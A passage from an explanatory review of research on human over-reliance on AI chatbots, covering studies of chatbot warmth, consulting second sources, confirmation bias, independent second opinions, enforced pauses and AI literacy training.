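Half the participants used a warm chatbot, which added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" to the same answers. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (p = .030). It raised the odds that they agreed with a right answer by almost as much (p = .057), so there is little reason to think the effect was limited to wrong answers. Warmth did not significantly reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. The analysis doesn't show whether it made people more confident in their answers.

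### Which second sources help?

People who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, were more accurate overall. The number of ordinary web pages they opened was unrelated to accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI tool may therefore be useful.

This is only a correlation. Participants were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did (p = .98), so those who used several AI tools may simply have been better at such tasks. Consulting AI sources was also associated with accepting the chatbot's right answers, but not clearly with correcting its wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict and chatbots tend to err, so a second AI might make the same mistake as the first. Ordinary web pages may also have helped more than the results suggest,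 if people opened more of them when a question was hard.

Longer research doesn't necessarily correct users' confidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants rated the probability of each option, saw GPT-4's answer, and rated the probabilities again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI before giving a final rating. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

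The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right and, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. Their final answers were 74% correct, or 73% if they had also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

Participants' notes suggest that one reason is that they often took finding nothing that contradicted GPT-4 as support for its answer. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence if the searcher wouldn't recognise one, and few laypeople know what would overturn a claim about evidence law. But the study had no group that did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, so the wrong answers may have looked convincing to laypeople anyway.

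A second opinion is worth more if the person giving it hasn't seen the first. Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure that keeps the judgments separate:

1. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

The procedure did better than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. Berger attributes this to people being bad at telling good AI advice from bad. The second person's judgment probably helped too, and someone using a chatbot alone would have to find a second person.

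### Answering first and slowing down

Users can keep some of that independence by deciding on an answer before they read the chatbot's. This is not enough by itself, because all the participants in Jones and colleagues' study answered first, and most still changed their minds on questions they were unsure about.

People's confidence in their first answer seems to matter more. Cohen and colleagues looked at 206 cases in which a student's first answer to a visual puzzle differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. The analysis controlled for whether the student and the AI were right, so confidence seems to have made students less likely to switch in general. This helps students whose confidence is well founded, but it also makes overconfident students less likely to accept a correction.

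The benefit of starting without an LLM may also depend on time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who were short of time wrote better essays if they had an LLM from the start, while those with enough time tended to do better if they began alone. We can't tell from essay quality whether starting alone also made their confidence more accurate.

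Enforced pauses have had some success. In an experiment described in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people had to wait ten seconds after seeing an AI's recommendation, but only when they had rated their trust in it above 8 out of 10. The pause made their decisions more accurate and reduced inappropriate reliance. When trust was low, the researchers instead delayed the recommendation by ten seconds and showed a message that the AI was thinking, but people were no less likely to reject good advice. So the timing of a pause, and who gets it, may matter more than the delay itself. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarises research showing that people skim when there is too little friction and find too much burdensome.

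### Does training make people discerning or only wary?

Short lessons about AI can make people reject good advice along with bad. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had 36 Estonian school students solve eight math puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. About half the students first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The others read only a general introduction.

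| | General introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right suggestions | 81% | 63% |
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 56% | 49% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.58 |

The full text significantly reduced acceptance of right suggestions but did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 25 points to 14, so if anything students became worse at telling good suggestions from bad. Their confidence hardly changed. With so few students, this is weak evidence about training in general.

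Taking longer didn't clearly make these students more discerning either. Those who spent longer on wrong suggestions accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on right suggestions rejected more of them.

According to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an article from the German research centre TRR 318, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found that urging people to be sceptical of an AI's image classifications tended to make them perform worse. But Puppart and Aru cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which reminders to verify an AI's information reduced both the acceptance of wrong advice and the rejection of right advice.

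Longer teaching may work better than a five-minute text. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a workshop improved how school students managed their use of an LLM on science problems two days later. But attendance depended on class timetables rather than random assignment, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) found that practicing with an AI's explanations did not make participants' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Participants were slightly more confident when wrong than when right, whether or not they had seen explanations during training. The AUC for how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones was about 0.43 with explanations and 0.45 without, where chance is 0.5.

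Training can also teach people which questions to take elsewhere, even if they can't recognise a wrong answer. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed Australian adults a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less willing to ask it about higher-risk problems but didn't change their willingness to ask about lower-risk ones. The trial measured people's intentions, so it can't show whether someone with chest pain would remember the lesson.
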